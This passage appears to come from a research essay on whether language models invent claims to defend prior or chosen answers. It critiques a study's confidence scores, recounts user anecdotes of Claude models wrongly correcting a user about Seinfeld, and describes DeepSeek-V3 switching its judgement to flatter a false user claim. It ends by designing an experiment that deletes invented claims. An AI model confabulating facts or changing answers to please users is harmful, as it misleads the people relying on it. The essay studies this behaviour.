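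Lathkar first marked the questions on which a more elaborate search system did better than Claude with ordinary passages. The main result, which is not an error rate, is the probability that Claude's answer to a marked question sounds more confident than its answer to an unmarked one. A probability above 0.5 means that Claude tends to sound more confident on the questions where it needs help. An answer sounds confident if it contains few hedges and many specific names.

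| Test | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, three steps | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Same answers, second measure of confidence | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Sonnet, three steps, no passages | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Sonnet, two steps | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.587 | – |
| Sonnet, four steps | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.486 |
| Haiku, three steps | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
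| Llama 3.1 8B, three steps | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |

Only the top row's score rises when the model gets one fact. The second measure of confidence also rose for Haiku, a smaller Claude model, from 0.614 to 0.662. Lathkar nevertheless proposes a law that the number of facts needed to trigger the effect is the number of steps divided by three, rounded down. For four-step questions, this law predicts a rise with one fact, but the score fell.

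The increase from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. With 99 marked questions and 61 unmarked ones, each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The paper tests whether each score differs from 0.5, but not whether the two scores differ from each other.

A more serious problem is that Lathkar reused the marks from the run without added facts. Suppose an added fact lets Claude correct a wrong answer and therefore sound more confident. The question is still marked wrong, so the score goes up even though Claude has made fewer errors. Counting confident wrong answers at each stage would avoid this.

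The effect may still be real, since an invented claim early in an answer seems to make later ones more likely. But the added facts were true and didn't contradict the model's prior, so there was no contrary evidence for a confabulation to protect that prior from.

### Stories from users

Users sometimes report exchanges in which a model seems to defend a belief. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes asking Claude Opus 4.8 about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to watching a soap opera. The blogger correctly remembered that Jerry took the test, but Claude said it was George, the show's habitual liar. Claude also gave George a girlfriend called Gwen and reassigned a famous line to fit the new plot.

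When the blogger repeated the same badly typed message 30 times, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user 19 times (63%), and its successor, Opus 5, did so twice (7%). But Opus 4.8 made only one error in 180 attempts when the question was clear and included no claim from the user. If those answers are the best measure of its prior, its wrong corrections contradicted that prior. Sonnet 4.6 did roughly the opposite. It never named Jerry in 36 attempts at the clear question, but accepted him in 31 of 36 attempts when the user named him.

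These results are too limited to generalise much from. The strongest concern one scene, which the blogger chose because a model had already got it wrong, and other Claude models did most of the grading. A user's vague recollection is weak evidence, so a model with good reason to disagree should sometimes do so. In the original reply, Claude named George before it mentioned Gwen, so Gwen can't have caused the mistake unless she had already appeared in Claude's hidden reasoning.

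Other users describe models that reach a conclusion and then drop it. In one account, ChatGPT worked through official figures showing that poultry can be safe below 165°F if held there long enough, but drifted back towards the standard advice in later replies. The model may have reverted to its prior, or the drift may have come from training to be cautious about food safety. There is no way to tell without repeated trials.

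### Four ways to read the evidence

If confabulation protects the prior, what a model invents should mostly support what it already believed. The best human example is patients who make excuses for a paralysed arm, but there is no good equivalent in models. Llama's inventions supported the document, and o4-mini sometimes argued at length for a false news report on questions it had answered correctly without the report.

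Another possibility, which fits more of the results, is that confabulation defends whichever answer the model has chosen. DeepSeek-V3 criticised a chatbot's reply, then praised the same reply after a user falsely said the model had preferred it. In the secret-choice experiment, the explanations matched whichever number sampling had produced. However, these reasons came after the answers, so they could only have helped defend the answers against a later challenge, which neither experiment tested.

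Both patterns might simply come from a model's tendency to produce probable text, which Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate clearly in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. They asked Llama 3 8B to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". When it counted letters in a long row, it was usually right if the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and almost always wrong otherwise.

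The researchers use "prior" for the probability the model gives a piece of text before it sees the problem. This is different from confidence that a claim is true, so it would be odd to say that Llama was defending a belief in the word "infield". Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved its performance on some of these tasks. A small amount of extra training did too, even on answers that the training had not included, which suggests that the model already had the information it needed.

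The same pull could produce invented reasons. In most writing, supporting sentences follow an answer, whether the answer came from memory or from a document. This is probably the simplest explanation of why inventions tend to agree with the answer next to them. But everything a model writes is in some sense probable text, so the explanation is too vague unless it also predicts that the answer and the invention have a common cause, and that removing the invention would therefore have little effect on the answer. That prediction may be too strong for a chain of thought, where an invented fact could easily affect the answer.

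Confabulation may be unrelated to a model's tendency to keep its prior answer when a document contradicts it. Models invent birthdays and references even without such a conflict, so some inventions will occur during a conflict by chance. Jeripity Venkata's study didn't include a comparison where the document agreed with the model, so it can't show whether conflict makes inventions more common.

### An experiment to separate them

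A better test would combine strong and weak priors with true and false evidence:

| | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | The model is consistently wrong and the document corrects it | The model is consistently right and the document misleads it |
| Weak prior | The model's answers vary and the document gives the right one | The model's answers vary and the document gives a wrong one |

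The experimenter would measure each prior by asking the question many times without a document, in different words and separate conversations. The true and false documents should be equally long, equally plausible and from the same kind of source. Some trials should have no document, and others should have one that agrees with the model's prior, to show how often the model invents things when no document contradicts it.

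In each trial, the model would write its reasoning and then answer. People who don't know the model's prior would check every factual claim in the reasoning and record which answer the claim supports. The trials should include cases where a strong prior is wrong and the document is right, because the model may then have to invent something to defend its own answer.

The next step is to delete an invented claim, along with any later text that depends on it, and have the model go straight from the edited reasoning to an answer. This is like the tests that edit a stated reason, but here the experimenter already knows that the claim is false and which side it supports. As in those tests, each version needs many samples, and so does a comparison version with an irrelevant sentence removed. If *K*ₙ is how often the original answer survives the removal of an irrelevant sentence, and *K*ᵢ is how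 often it survives the removal of the invented claim, then

effect of the invention = *K*ₙ − *K*ᵢ

Suppose that a model keeps a wrong answer 88% of the time without the irrelevant sentence and 60% of the time without the invention. The invention's effect is then 28 percentage points. The four readings predict different results:

| Reading | Which answer the inventions support | Effect of deleting one |
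|---|---|---|
| Defends the prior | Mostly the prior, especially a strong one | Large when the model kept its prior |
| Defends the chosen answer | Whichever answer the model gives | Large for both answers |
| Pull of probable text | Whichever answer the text already favours | Small for both answers |
| Unrelated | Either, and no more often than without a conflict | Small for both answers |

A further comparison would delete a *true* claim that supports the same answer. If that has as large an effect as deleting a false one, the model depends on reasons in general, and false ones have no special role.

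The experiment would need many trials. At Llama's corrected rate of about 9%, collecting 200 inventions would take about 2,200 responses, and most other models would need more. The experiment would work best on open models that show all their reasoning, because the experimenter can't delete an invention without seeing it.

The hardest part would be finding comparable questions for all four conditions, since facts that a model consistently gets wrong may differ in other ways from facts it knows well. An experimenter could address this by training a small model on fictional facts, repeating some hundreds of times and others only a few, and deciding separately which are true in the fictional world. The same fact could then be a strong prior in one copy of the model and a weak one in another.
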